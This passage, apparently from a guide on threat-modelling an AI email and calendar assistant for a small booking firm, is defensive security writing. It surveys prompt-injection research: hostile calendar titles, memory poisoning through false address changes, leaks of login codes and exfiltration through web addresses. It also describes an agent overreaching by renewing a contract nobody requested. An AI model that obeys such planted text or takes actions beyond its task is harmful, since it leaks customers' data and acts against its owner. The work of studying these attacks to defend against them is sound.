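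The main alternative is to catch hostile messages before the model acts on them, but such defences have a poor record. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers could keep revising their attacks, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

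Listing the systems the assistant can log in to is not enough to define its scope. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent has permission to pay this vendor, and the price is within its limit, so it might try to renew the subscription to keep the invoices moving. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user's task called for, and it can happen without an attacker.

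Strict enforcement does not make up for a careless decision about scope. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks every action an agent proposes against a written grant and blocks anything outside it. With a narrow grant, none of 45 simulated attacks succeeded. When the researchers added one external destination for convenience and changed nothing else, 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the program enforced the grant correctly both times. Those 30 attacks depended on the added destination, so the figure is not an estimate of real attack rates.

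### Does the job need an agent?

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that teams bury decisions about scope in prompts and tool settings when they should treat them as requirements. They propose two documents. Before choosing an architecture, a team fills in the Agency Justification Record to decide whether the job needs an agent or something simpler would do. If the job needs an agent, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy, which sets out what the agent may do and under whose supervision.

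The record has six criteria, and a job that meets most of them is a strong candidate for an agent. The booking firm's record could look like this.

| Criterion | The booking firm's answer | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task: nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance | A plain change of date always takes the same steps. A message that moves one booking, adds a guest and disputes a payment does not. | Partly |
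| Unstructured context: the task requires interpreting free text | Customers write in their own words and often leave out the booking number. | Yes |
| Actions across several systems | The task involves the mailbox, the calendar and the booking records. | Yes |
| Progress that someone can evaluate | The owner can compare the calendar with the customer's request. | Yes |
| Bounded risk | The application can restore an old calendar entry, but nobody can recall a sent email. | Only if the owner approves outgoing mail |
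| Measurable advantage over the present method | The assistant must halve the time the owner spends on 200 booking requests, with no more wrong bookings than now. | To be measured |

Arora and colleagues want the threshold in the last row written down before anyone builds the agent, so that the team can't decide afterwards that whatever it achieved was good enough. In their example, a hospital agent has to reduce discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 cases.

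The record also lists conditions that rule out an agent no matter how many criteria the job meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the design uses several agents for neatness without a demonstrated gain.

The condition about fixed workflows matters for the booking firm because an online form that shows free slots and lets customers move their own bookings would handle simple date changes without a language model. If most of the firm's mail asks for such changes, the owner should get a form and consider an assistant only for the rest. Arora and colleagues reject one of their own two examples, an automated code reviewer, for similar reasons. Its work is largely predictable and it fails four of the six criteria, so they recommend an ordinary prompted model.

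The condition about irreversible actions is harder to apply. Read strictly, it would rule out any assistant that can send mail. It would also rule out the hospital agent, which Arora and colleagues accept because a clinician must sign off before any discharge is final. The condition makes more sense if it covers only what the agent can complete alone. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the owner must approve every message before it is sent, the most the assistant can produce with its mail tool is a draft.

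None of the six criteria covers who wrote the text that the agent reads. They count free text as a reason to use an agent, which is right as far as usefulness goes, because ordinary code handles free text badly. But in a mailbox, free text from strangers is also how attacks arrive, so the firm should add this to the record as a drawback.

### The delegation policy and its three tiers

The Agentic Delegation Policy has six parts. Filled in for the booking firm, it could begin as follows.

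| Part | What the team decides | The booking firm's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, what counts as success, and when the agent must stop | Deal with customers' requests to make, move or cancel a booking. Stop after two failed attempts, or if a message matches no booking. |
| Authority | What the agent may do, and with how much oversight | See the tiers below. |
| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, which one takes precedence, and what to keep for how long | The booking record takes precedence over an email. The application deletes the text of each task when the task ends and stores nothing from customers' mail for later use. |
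| Coordination | When to ask or hand over, and which combinations of tools to forbid | Ask the owner if two customers want the same slot. Open no web pages once booking records are in the task. |
| Assurance | Logs, checks, and attacks to try before launch | Log every tool call and its approval. Test with hostile emails and invitations. |
| Evolution | What to recheck after a change | Repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or a tool. |

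The agent's authority has three tiers. It may take autonomous actions without review, must propose advisory actions and wait for a person to approve them, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever instructions it receives. Arora and colleagues give read-only operations as an example of autonomous actions. The firm's tools would fall into these tiers under their definitions.

| Tool | Tier | Reason |
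|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Autonomous | It changes nothing, and the owner could not tell which messages to withhold without reading them first. |
| Read the calendar | Autonomous | It changes nothing, and every booking request needs it. |
| Look up booking records | Autonomous | It changes nothing, and the assistant needs it to identify the customer's booking. |
| Open web pages | Autonomous | It appears to be only another form of reading. |
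| Edit the calendar | Advisory | A wrong change can cost a customer an appointment, and the owner can check a proposed change at a glance. |
| Send mail | Advisory | Nobody can recall a sent message. |
| Change booking records, delete mail, make payments | Prohibited | The assistant's job does not require them, so the application does not offer these tools to the model. |

The application has to enforce the prohibited tier by leaving the tools out, since the model may not obey a prohibition in its prompt.

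There is little evidence yet that these documents make agents safer. Arora and colleagues developed them in consultation with two senior practitioners, one from enterprise software and one from healthcare, and illustrated them with two constructed examples. They report no field trial and call testing on real systems the immediate next step. According to the survey by Ge and colleagues, studies of delegation requirements in general rely on expert review, comparisons of configurations, and analyses of which threats the requirements cover. None of these methods measures whether an assistant with a delegation policy leaks less than one without. The booking firm can still use both documents as checklists, since filling them in takes an afternoon and reveals choices that someone would otherwise make by accident.

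### One tool, two very different calls

The assistant can use the same mail tool to tell a customer that Saturday at ten is fine or to send a stranger the whole week's bookings. If sending is autonomous, a hostile email can cause that leak. If sending is advisory, the owner has to approve every routine confirmation, which takes time and helps only if the owner reads each one. No single tier suits the tool, so the firm has to assign a tier to each kind of tool call.

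*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several ways to narrow a permission, such as making it depend on a condition or expire at a set time. For example, the assistant could send mail without approval only if the recipient's address matches the booking record, the message concerns that booking, and the owner's request is still open. Each grant in DelegateGuard similarly specifies its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, and the permitted operations and destinations. In five test cases, an agent tried to send data outside its grant to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts, which a plain list of allowed destinations let through.

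These conditions fail if the attacker is a customer, because the address in the booking record is then the attacker's own. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. A monitor that ignores message content has to treat a harmless message and one full of secrets alike if they share a sender, purpose, declared data type and destination. Any permitted destination that an attacker can see is therefore a possible leak. In one of their experiments, DelegateGuard reduced successful leaks from 38 to 9 in 45 attacked runs, and all nine went through a code review comment that outsiders could read. A different monitor, which searched outgoing text for the secret, stopped every leak in a related test but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because they too had to deliver private data.

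The booking firm has a simpler solution because its confirmations are nearly identical. Ordinary code can write each one from a template and take the date from the calendar, so the model chooses only which booking to confirm. Any reply in the model's own words would still need the owner's approval.

### Reading can be the dangerous step

Reading belongs in the autonomous tier if the only concern is what an action changes. But reading is also how an attacker's text reaches a mail assistant's model, as in the Gemini leak. Arora and colleagues recognize this risk. Their hospital agent reads patients' charts without review, and one of the attacks they plan to test puts hostile instructions in a discharge note. However, their tiers do not distinguish reading a stranger's email from reading the firm's own price list.

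OpenAI points out that approval before sending does not undo the assistant's earlier reading of private data, or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. In the booking firm, that path is the web tool. It is in the autonomous tier because opening a page looks like reading, but the page's address can carry data out. The firm should prohibit the tool for booking requests or restrict it to a fixed list of addresses. It should also limit what the reading tools return. The calendar tool can show free times without names, and the records tool can return only the booking of the customer who wrote.

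*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) shows how easily a careful specification can overlook this problem. It proposes an "Agentic Job Description", which covers the agent's mission, the systems and people it deals with, its authority and limits, the information it works from, and the evidence that it has done the job. The description builds on Michael Jackson's theory of problem frames, in which a specification can satisfy a requirement only in combination with facts about the world outside the software. For example, a successful call to a hotel's booking system does not prove that the traveller has a room, so the agent has to check.

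In Park's main example, a business travel assistant may make temporary bookings and submit draft payments within company limits. It confirms the bookings by looking for tickets in the user's mailbox and asks the user to approve the itinerary. The mailbox check is unreliable because anyone can send a message that looks like a ticket. The assistant also stores confirmed results for later tasks, so a fake ticket that the user accepted could affect future trips too. The booking assistant should confirm a change by reading the calendar entry itself. Arora and colleagues criticize Park's framework for lacking graduated authority and rules for memory. Park presents the case studies as conceptual and is looking for partners to test the framework in industry.

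### Meta's Rule of Two

Tiers apply to one action at a time, but data theft takes a sequence of actions. The coordination part of the delegation policy can forbid dangerous combinations, though the team still has to work out which ones those are. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a general answer. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

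- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

To steal data, an attacker has to get text in front of the model, have the agent obtain something valuable, and get it out. Each step depends on a different property of the agent, so if the agent lacks one of them, the theft fails even when the model follows the attacker's text. Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The trifecta covered only theft, and Meta added the power to change things, which brings in harms such as a deleted calendar.

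The booking assistant has all three properties. It reads mail from anyone, can look up customers' records, and can send messages, edit the calendar and open web pages. Meta's example, an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, also has all three. The firm has four options.

- Stop reading untrusted text. Meta suggests that Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The firm would lose its new customers this way, and an existing customer could still attack it. An online form with fixed choices would work better, since a customer could pick a date but could not write a paragraph.
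- Take away private data and sensitive systems. The assistant could then answer questions about prices and opening hours, but it could not move a booking.
- Take away unsupervised effects. The assistant reads the mail and the records, drafts the reply and the calendar change, and waits for the owner. Meta requires the same supervision, or another reliable check, for an agent that keeps all three properties, so for this firm the two designs are practically identical.
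- Divide the work between sessions. The part that reads customers' mail has no access to the records and cannot send anything, and the part that can act never sees the mail.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts outward effects. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also restricts or turns off other features, including live connections to outside services and ChatGPT's agent mode. Administrators of company accounts can choose which actions in which apps remain available. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, but considers it unnecessary for most users. The setting would remove much of what the booking firm wants from an assistant.

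Dividing the work between two agents preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a design in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes limited hints to another, which takes the privileged actions. For the booking firm, the hint could be just a booking number and a date. The application would check that the booking belongs to the sender and then pass both values to a new session. If the application can verify who the sender is, the worst a hostile email could do is request a strange date for the sender's own appointment. The protection depends on keeping the hint this narrow, because free text could carry the attacker's instructions to the privileged agent. Requests that don't fit the two fields would go to the owner.

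### Harm with only two properties

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private-data property also covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that property can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

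The reply answers the objection, but the team then has to judge correctly which systems are sensitive. The booking firm's calendar is sensitive whenever the assistant can edit it, because the firm can't work without its schedule. The firm might miss this, since it tells anyone who asks which slots are free. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and edits the calendar unsupervised has all three properties, even if it never sees a phone number.

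Other pairs leave risks too. An assistant that reads no untrusted text can still make mistakes or overreach, as OpenAI's invoice agent might. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. An assistant that reads mail and records but can't act alone can still mislead its owner, as in Barracuda's example of the false payment task. Rescorla makes the same point about all defences that only limit what a compromised model can do. They can block a harmful action, but not a biased answer, such as a favourable review prompted by instructions hidden in a paper.

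Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but a small firm could lose more from one diverted payment than from a leaked list of appointments. The firm therefore also needs a rule that its owner must call the supplier on a known number before changing payment details on the basis of a summary. In a goal model this rule would be an expectation, since no setting in the assistant can make the owner call.

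## Identifying assets, attackers and entry points

Once the booking firm has decided what its assistant may do, the team can work out who could misuse it and how. The team needs to list every entry point, meaning every channel through which content written by someone other than the owner reaches the model. Customers' email is the most obvious one.

### Drawing the data flows

The team can build the list in four steps:

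1. Draw every flow of data into and out of the model.
2. List each input separately, down to single fields such as an event's title.
3. Write down who can put text into each input, including anyone who can do so without the owner's agreement.
4. Mark each place where an outsider's text meets private data or a tool.

In the booking firm, the model receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the owner's request, and data the application fetches from the mailbox, the calendar, the booking records and the web. Its output goes to customers by email, to guests through the calendar, to websites in the URLs it opens, and to the owner as a summary. Most of the inputs look internal because they come from the firm's own accounts. The team needs a trust boundary between the mailbox and the model, in addition to the one that would conventionally go at the mail server, because storing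 a stranger's email in the firm's inbox does not make it more trustworthy.

Individual fields matter because attackers can use the ones that people seldom read. Miggo put its attack text in an event's description. *Not an A11y* (2026), which studies assistants that read the screen through Android's accessibility service, lists more such places on phones, including notifications, notes, contact fields and screen elements that the user cannot see. The booking records may also contain text from outsiders. If customers type their names and special requests into a web form, the records are an entry point as well as private data.

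Some flows would not appear on any diagram the firm could draw. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw that Check Point Research found in the isolated environments where ChatGPT runs code. Different users' environments could all reach one internal service for installing software and leave text there for the others to read. In Check Point's demonstration, a victim's assistant read instructions from this service and sent the victim's Gmail data back through it. OpenAI has closed this path. A small firm can't find such a service alone, but it can ask its supplier which components different customers share.

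For the fourth step, the team should assume that any item loaded during a task can affect how the assistant handles the others, because they all end up in the same text. The order makes little difference, since a hostile message that arrives first can influence what the assistant looks up, and one that arrives last can influence where it sends the results. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) points out that a message found during a search can direct the assistant to any tool it holds, including those meant for unrelated tasks. The team should therefore record every tool available during a task, even those the task does not need.

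*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lists the origin of prompts, the provenance of data and access to resources among the design choices that affect a language-model system's security. The booking firm's table covers all three.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the text can meet | What the team should find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, including subject lines and hidden text | Anyone who has the firm's address | Booking records, the calendar and the mail tool | Whether the application can verify the sender |
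| Attachments | The sender, or whoever made a file that the sender forwards | The same data and tools as the email | Which file types the application turns into text |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone, or only known senders, depending on the settings | Other customers' appointments and the calendar tool | Which setting is active |
| Shared files | Everyone who can edit the file, even after the owner has read it | Any data the task has loaded | Who can edit each file |
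| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment or review | Any data the task has loaded, and the web tool | Which sites the assistant really needs |
| Free text in booking records | Customers, through the booking form | Other records and the calendar | Which fields accept free text |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems | Every request, because the descriptions load first | Whether a supplier can change a description without notice |
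| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant saves | Every later task that retrieves the note | Where each saved note came from |
| The owner's request | The owner, and anyone whose link or text the owner uses | Everything | Whether a link can fill in a request |

Outsiders can add entries to the calendar, which is easy to mistake for the firm's own data. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way* explains that with Google Calendar's "From everyone" setting, an invitation appears in the calendar before the recipient has answered it. Stricter settings add only invitations from known senders, or add an invitation only after the recipient responds by email.

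Filtering mail doesn't close this route, because an event can reach the calendar even when a security product has quarantined the email that carried it, according to Help Net Security's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026). The security company Check Point counted more than 740,000 emails with malicious invitations in the first two weeks of October 2026, up from a few thousand a month in April. The campaigns it described tried to trick people into giving away Microsoft passwords, so the figures don't measure attacks on assistants. But attackers already use calendar invitations heavily, and an assistant that loads the week's events would read any malicious ones among them.

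Tool descriptions need a different kind of check because the owner never sees them. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a malicious calculator plug-in that waits for a particular prompt and then acts with the agent's privileges. If the booking firm adds an outside text-messaging tool, the tool's supplier can insert text into every request the assistant handles. The firm should treat the supplier as a potential attacker, or at least as someone an attacker could compromise.

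### Stored memory

Many assistants save notes between tasks, such as a customer's preferred day or a colleague's new address. The booking firm's delegation policy forbids saving notes from customers' mail, but some products save notes automatically, so the team should check that theirs complies. A saved note can cause harm weeks after the owner has deleted the original email. By then, the assistant may treat the note as something the owner said.

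Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested whether an attacker could plant content in an agent's memory that the agent would later act on. They used a simulated office with mail and a calendar, and five agent designs, each with four small or inexpensive models. The agents first processed five days of ordinary events. The researchers then sent a hostile email or invitation, and later made a harmless request that was likely to retrieve what the agent had saved from it. In the paper's example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user next writes to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, the agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

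Filters that look for instructions are poorly suited to this attack because a hostile message, such as a false change of address, need not contain any. One filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of the hostile messages. A general-purpose model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the messages written as orders, but only 6% of those written as false facts or polite requests.

Torres and colleagues propose judging each note by its source as well as its content. In the middle of their three versions, a language model gives each candidate note four scores between 0 and 1: how identifiable its source is (*o*), how much its type resembles an instruction (*t*), how useful it is (*u*) and how reliable it is (*r*). Ordinary code then calculates

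usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and saves the note only if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction (*t* = 1) from an untrusted email (*o* = 0.2) has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the code rejects it. Contact details have a *t* of only 0.1, so a false address from the same email scores 0.08. If the model considers the address essential (*u* = 1), its usefulness is at least 0.6 and the code saves it, even with a reliability of zero. The formula can thus admit the very attack in the researchers' illustration. In the tests, this version still saved at least 70% of the hostile notes with the GPT and Gemini models.

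Their strictest version uses seven checks and a second model that looks for signs of manipulation in the first. It reduced the share of hostile notes that the agent saved to an average of 15%, except with the small Llama model, which saved 77%. Checking notes again when the agent retrieves them brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12%, or 20% with Llama. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. These gaps are another reason for the booking firm to have ordinary code fill in customers' addresses.

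Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set a harder test for the attacker by putting one hostile email among harmless ones on a real mail server. The attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false memory from the email, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. It succeeded in most test cases on two agent systems. Some of these agents check the inbox on a schedule and notify the user only when a preset condition is met. During these checks, a message can reach memory without the user requesting anything, so the team should add scheduled runs to its diagram.

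Companies already try to plant memories in real AI products. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence what an assistant remembers. Most were behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. The button opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were ordinary businesses looking for recommendations. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

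### Who the attacker is

The user of a mail assistant is usually the victim, and the attacker needs only an email address and minimal technical skill. In a case study in *MATRA* (2026), the attacker is a malicious customer of a booking platform who writes to customer support. Such attackers can't watch the assistant's response and adjust the message, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they can test messages on their own copy of a similar assistant.

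The attacker uses the owner's permissions, so the calendar service receives a valid request from the owner's account and carries it out. A stronger password or a second login step would not help, because the owner has already logged in.

Torres and colleagues distinguish external attackers, who know only what is public, from internal ones, who have a working relationship with the user's organisation. Employees, contractors and suppliers know names, current projects and usual procedures, so they can write more convincing messages. A customer of the booking firm has some similar advantages, including a genuine booking and a copy of the firm's usual confirmation.

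Potential attackers want different things. A customer might want a refund or someone else's appointment. A departing employee could want the customer list, and a supplier could want a payment sent to a new account. A customer's former partner might want to know when that customer will be at the firm. The former partner would then be using the owner only to reach the customer, who has never used the assistant and may not know it exists.

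The team therefore shouldn't treat a known sender as trusted. Even a well-meaning sender may have lost control of an account. *SoK* includes an attacker who takes over the email account an agent uses for reports and sends the agent instructions through what looks like a legitimate channel.

### The Gemini study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out this whole exercise on a commercial product, Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Their method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The analyst lists assets and adversaries, scores the impact and likelihood of each threat, combines the scores into a risk rating, and then rates the risk again with defences in place.

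The user in their analysis is a private individual with four groups of assets:

- personal data, such as emails, photos, contacts and calendar entries
- applications that the assistant controls, such as a web browser
- the user's "mode and mood", which covers current location, live sound or video, and mental state
- devices, including the phone itself and connected home appliances

The adversaries are mostly people with ordinary motives. A boss or spouse wants to know where the user is, a burglar wants a window open, a marketer wants to promote a product, a detective or colleague wants the user's data, and an obsessive fan wants video. Nassi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's email address and has no expertise in attacking AI models. The calendar's "known senders" setting would offer little protection against a spouse or colleague.

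In most of the demonstrations, the attacker put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation. The harmful action often came one turn later, when the user thanked the assistant. Gemini used a main model that delegated work to separate agents for the calendar, mail and home devices. Google had kept each agent's working text private and allowed only the main model to start another agent. But the calendar agent returned its output, including the attacker's title, to the main model, which could then start the home agent. A team that diagrammed only the separate agents would have missed this path from the calendar to the home devices.

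The study's attacks fall into five threat classes. Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation, while long-term memory poisoning leaves a note that persists after the conversation ends. Tool misuse uses an agent's own tools to harm the user. Automatic agent invocation starts a different agent, and automatic app invocation starts another application on an Android phone.

| Attack | Threat class | Impact | Risk | Risk with the researchers' proposed defences |
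|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or distressing content | Short-term context poisoning | Moderate | High | Low |
| Spam | Short-term context poisoning | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Short-term context poisoning | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory poisoning | Negligible | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding calendar events | Tool misuse | Minor | Medium | Very low |
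| Opening the user's windows | Automatic agent invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Automatic agent invocation | Moderate | High | Low |
| Switching lights on or off | Automatic agent invocation | Moderate | High | Low |
| Downloading a file to the phone | Automatic app invocation | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Finding the user's location | Automatic app invocation | Moderate | High | Low |
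| Streaming video of the user | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Automatic app invocation | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| A worm that spreads by email | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues count 14 demonstrated attacks, but their evidence for some is less direct. They argue that phishing would work because their spam attack did, and that a worm could use the same route as the email theft. For disinformation, they rely on another researcher's earlier work.

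### How the study scored risk

An attack's impact has four factors: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Each has five levels, from negligible to critical, and the highest level among them becomes the attack's overall impact. An attack that opens a window costs the user nothing directly and is easy to reverse, but a burglar could climb in (severe for safety) or someone could photograph the user at home (critical for privacy), so its overall impact is critical.

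Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. For most of the attacks, the scores are:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree or similar skills
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attacker can act at any time
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the user's email address
- preparation time: 3, for less than a day
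- user interaction: 2, because the user only has to ask a routine question

The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for user interaction because the victim also has to type in personal details. Its average falls to 13/6, or about 2.17, which counts as "likely".

These scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt. They don't include how often the model complies or how many people attempt the attack, so a rating of "very likely" doesn't predict how often it will happen or succeed. Averaging can also hide a serious obstacle, since an attack with five scores of 3 and one of 0 would still average 2.5. Because 13 of the 14 attacks have the same likelihood, the differences in risk among those 13 come entirely from impact.

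The paper's main result is that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk. Its text lists ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The 73% figure matches 11 of the 15 rows in its table, which lists video streaming twice because the researchers triggered it by both invitation and email. This difference is small, and the impact ratings matter more to a team that wants to reuse the study. Deleting a calendar event is a minor inconvenience for a private person who can reschedule a meeting, but the booking firm could lose a day's income if Saturday's appointments were deleted. If the firm rated that impact as severe, the risk would rise from medium to very high.

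### Google's defences and the revised ratings

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement included in the paper, Google calls the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them working against the live product. Google still gave the fixes high priority. It extended user confirmations for sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious web addresses, and deployed classifiers to detect malicious instructions.

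Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how some of these work. Gemini may ask the user to confirm before it deletes a calendar event, and it replaces an unsafe link in a summary with a notice. The application also surrounds outside content with reminders to stay on the user's task, and tells users when it has blocked something. Gavish reported that by April 2026 Google also had central policies for which tools could follow one another, and that engineers could change these policies without retraining a model.

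Nassi and colleagues calculated the revised ratings in the last column of the study's table for a set of measures they proposed, not for these defences. Under their proposals, agents would not share their working text, and the assistant would need confirmation before using several tools in a row or acting on outside data. Fixed rules would check each agent's inputs and outputs. The application would also compare the result of a request with and without the outside content, and consult the user if the two differed.

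The researchers judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised computers (scored 1), doctoral-level AI skills (1), details of how Google had built the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The window of opportunity would still score 3 and user interaction 2. The six scores average about 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". Six risks fall to medium, four to low and four to very low.

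Nobody tested whether an attack would become that difficult. If preparation took less than a month and scored 1, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high. Miggo's calendar leak is a reason for caution because it got past the measures Google had deployed, though it did not test the ones the researchers proposed.

### What a mailbox holds

Nassi and colleagues define an asset as anything valuable to the user's safety, security or privacy. This definition works for someone's lights and location, but a mailbox also contains things that matter to other people or give access to other systems. The booking firm's list of assets could look like this.

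| Asset | What an attack could do | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, phone numbers and appointments | Reveal them to a stranger or to someone the customer is avoiding | The customers, and then the firm |
| Login codes and password-reset links | Give an attacker access to the firm's other accounts | The firm, and anyone whose data those accounts hold |
| The owner's standing with correspondents | Send false payment requests in the owner's name | Customers who pay, and the firm when they stop trusting it |
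| The calendar | Move or delete appointments | Customers who arrive for them, and the firm |
| The assistant's summaries | Misstate an invoice or hide a complaint | The firm, and the customer who complained |
| Stored memory | Redirect later messages to a false address | Whoever the owner meant to write to |

The largest gap in the Gemini study's list is its treatment of customers' data. The analysis includes other people's details because the assistant can access contacts and emails, but the privacy score measures harm to the user. A leak of the firm's whole appointment book would rate "severe", the same as a leak of one person's own meetings. The firm needs to score harm to customers separately so that the result reflects how many people are affected.

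Login codes in an inbox can help an attacker get into accounts for which the assistant has no tool. In a test case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the user asks an assistant to check the mail and deal with pending requests. The inbox contains a genuine Google verification code and a hostile message. The assistant reads both and forwards the code to the attacker. The booking firm's assistant has no access to the bank, but it can read any login codes the bank sends by email. The team could exclude such messages from the assistant's searches, since no booking request needs them.

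The owner's reputation is an asset that is harder to measure. Customers open the firm's messages and act on them because they know the sender, so the mail tool is valuable to an attacker even if there is nothing to steal. The worm in the Gemini study would exploit the same trust by extracting contacts from one victim's mail and writing to them. A customer who loses money because of a message from the owner's real address will probably blame the owner, even if the assistant wrote it.

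### Whether STRIDE-AI captures an obeyed email

With this inventory, the team could return to the six STRIDE categories to look for threats. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) redefine each category for AI systems because they consider the originals too closely tied to predictable software. The last column below applies the original categories to what the booking assistant could do after obeying a hostile email.

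| STRIDE category | STRIDE-AI's version | Possible effect of an obeyed email |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation: a fake model service collects users' prompts | A customer receives the attacker's message in the owner's name |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning: false training data changes the model's behaviour | The assistant moves or changes bookings |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss: nobody can trace an output to its source | The log does not record which email caused a change |
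| Information disclosure | Model inversion: repeated questions extract training data | The week's bookings go to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion: costly inputs slow the model down | Saturday's calendar is empty |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass: prompts defeat the model's safety training | An outsider gains the use of the owner's access |

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify an assistant obeying instructions in an email as alignment bypass. The label suits the example in their table, a user who persuades a model to produce forbidden content. It fits the booking firm poorly, because forwarding a list of appointments need not violate any safety training and is wrong only because a stranger asked for it.

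The other new definitions focus on the model and its training rather than the assistant's data and tools. An analyst who took them literally would look for leaks of training data and miss a leak of the mailbox. Provenance loss is the useful exception, because the firm needs to trace every action to the text that caused it. Otherwise, the team would do better to keep the original categories and apply them to the assistant's possible actions at each place marked on the diagram.

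STRIDE-AI's case study supports starting with the diagram. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz examined a chatbot, built on the small model Llama-3-8b, that answered product questions and read customers' emails. They mapped the attack surface first and identified untrusted emails in the model's input as a critical attack route before they applied any threat category. They then tried 50 hostile prompts, three times each. After they stripped markup from the emails and wrapped the text in tags, the attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, it fell from 75% to 10%.

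The result comes from one sandbox test of one small model, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that it may not carry over to other systems. They do not report trying to adapt the attacks to the new defences. Ye and colleagues found that tags had little effect on how models identified the speaker, which is a reason to doubt that the wrapping would stop an attacker who rewrote the email.

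## Defining when an action violates security

After listing its attackers and entry points, a team needs to decide which of the assistant's actions count as violations. A rule against following any instructions in incoming mail would forbid most of the assistant's useful work, because even "please move me to Saturday" is an instruction.

A list of forbidden actions is not enough to define security violations, because the same action can be harmful in one situation and legitimate in another. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two collections of simulated attacks used to test agents. For every task, they described a situation in which a user would ask for the same action. For example, sending $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks suspicious, but a home buyer with a daily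 transfer limit might do it too. One of the researchers invented these situations, so they don't show how common such legitimate requests are. A filter that flags such transfers may usually be right, but a security requirement must also specify when they are legitimate.

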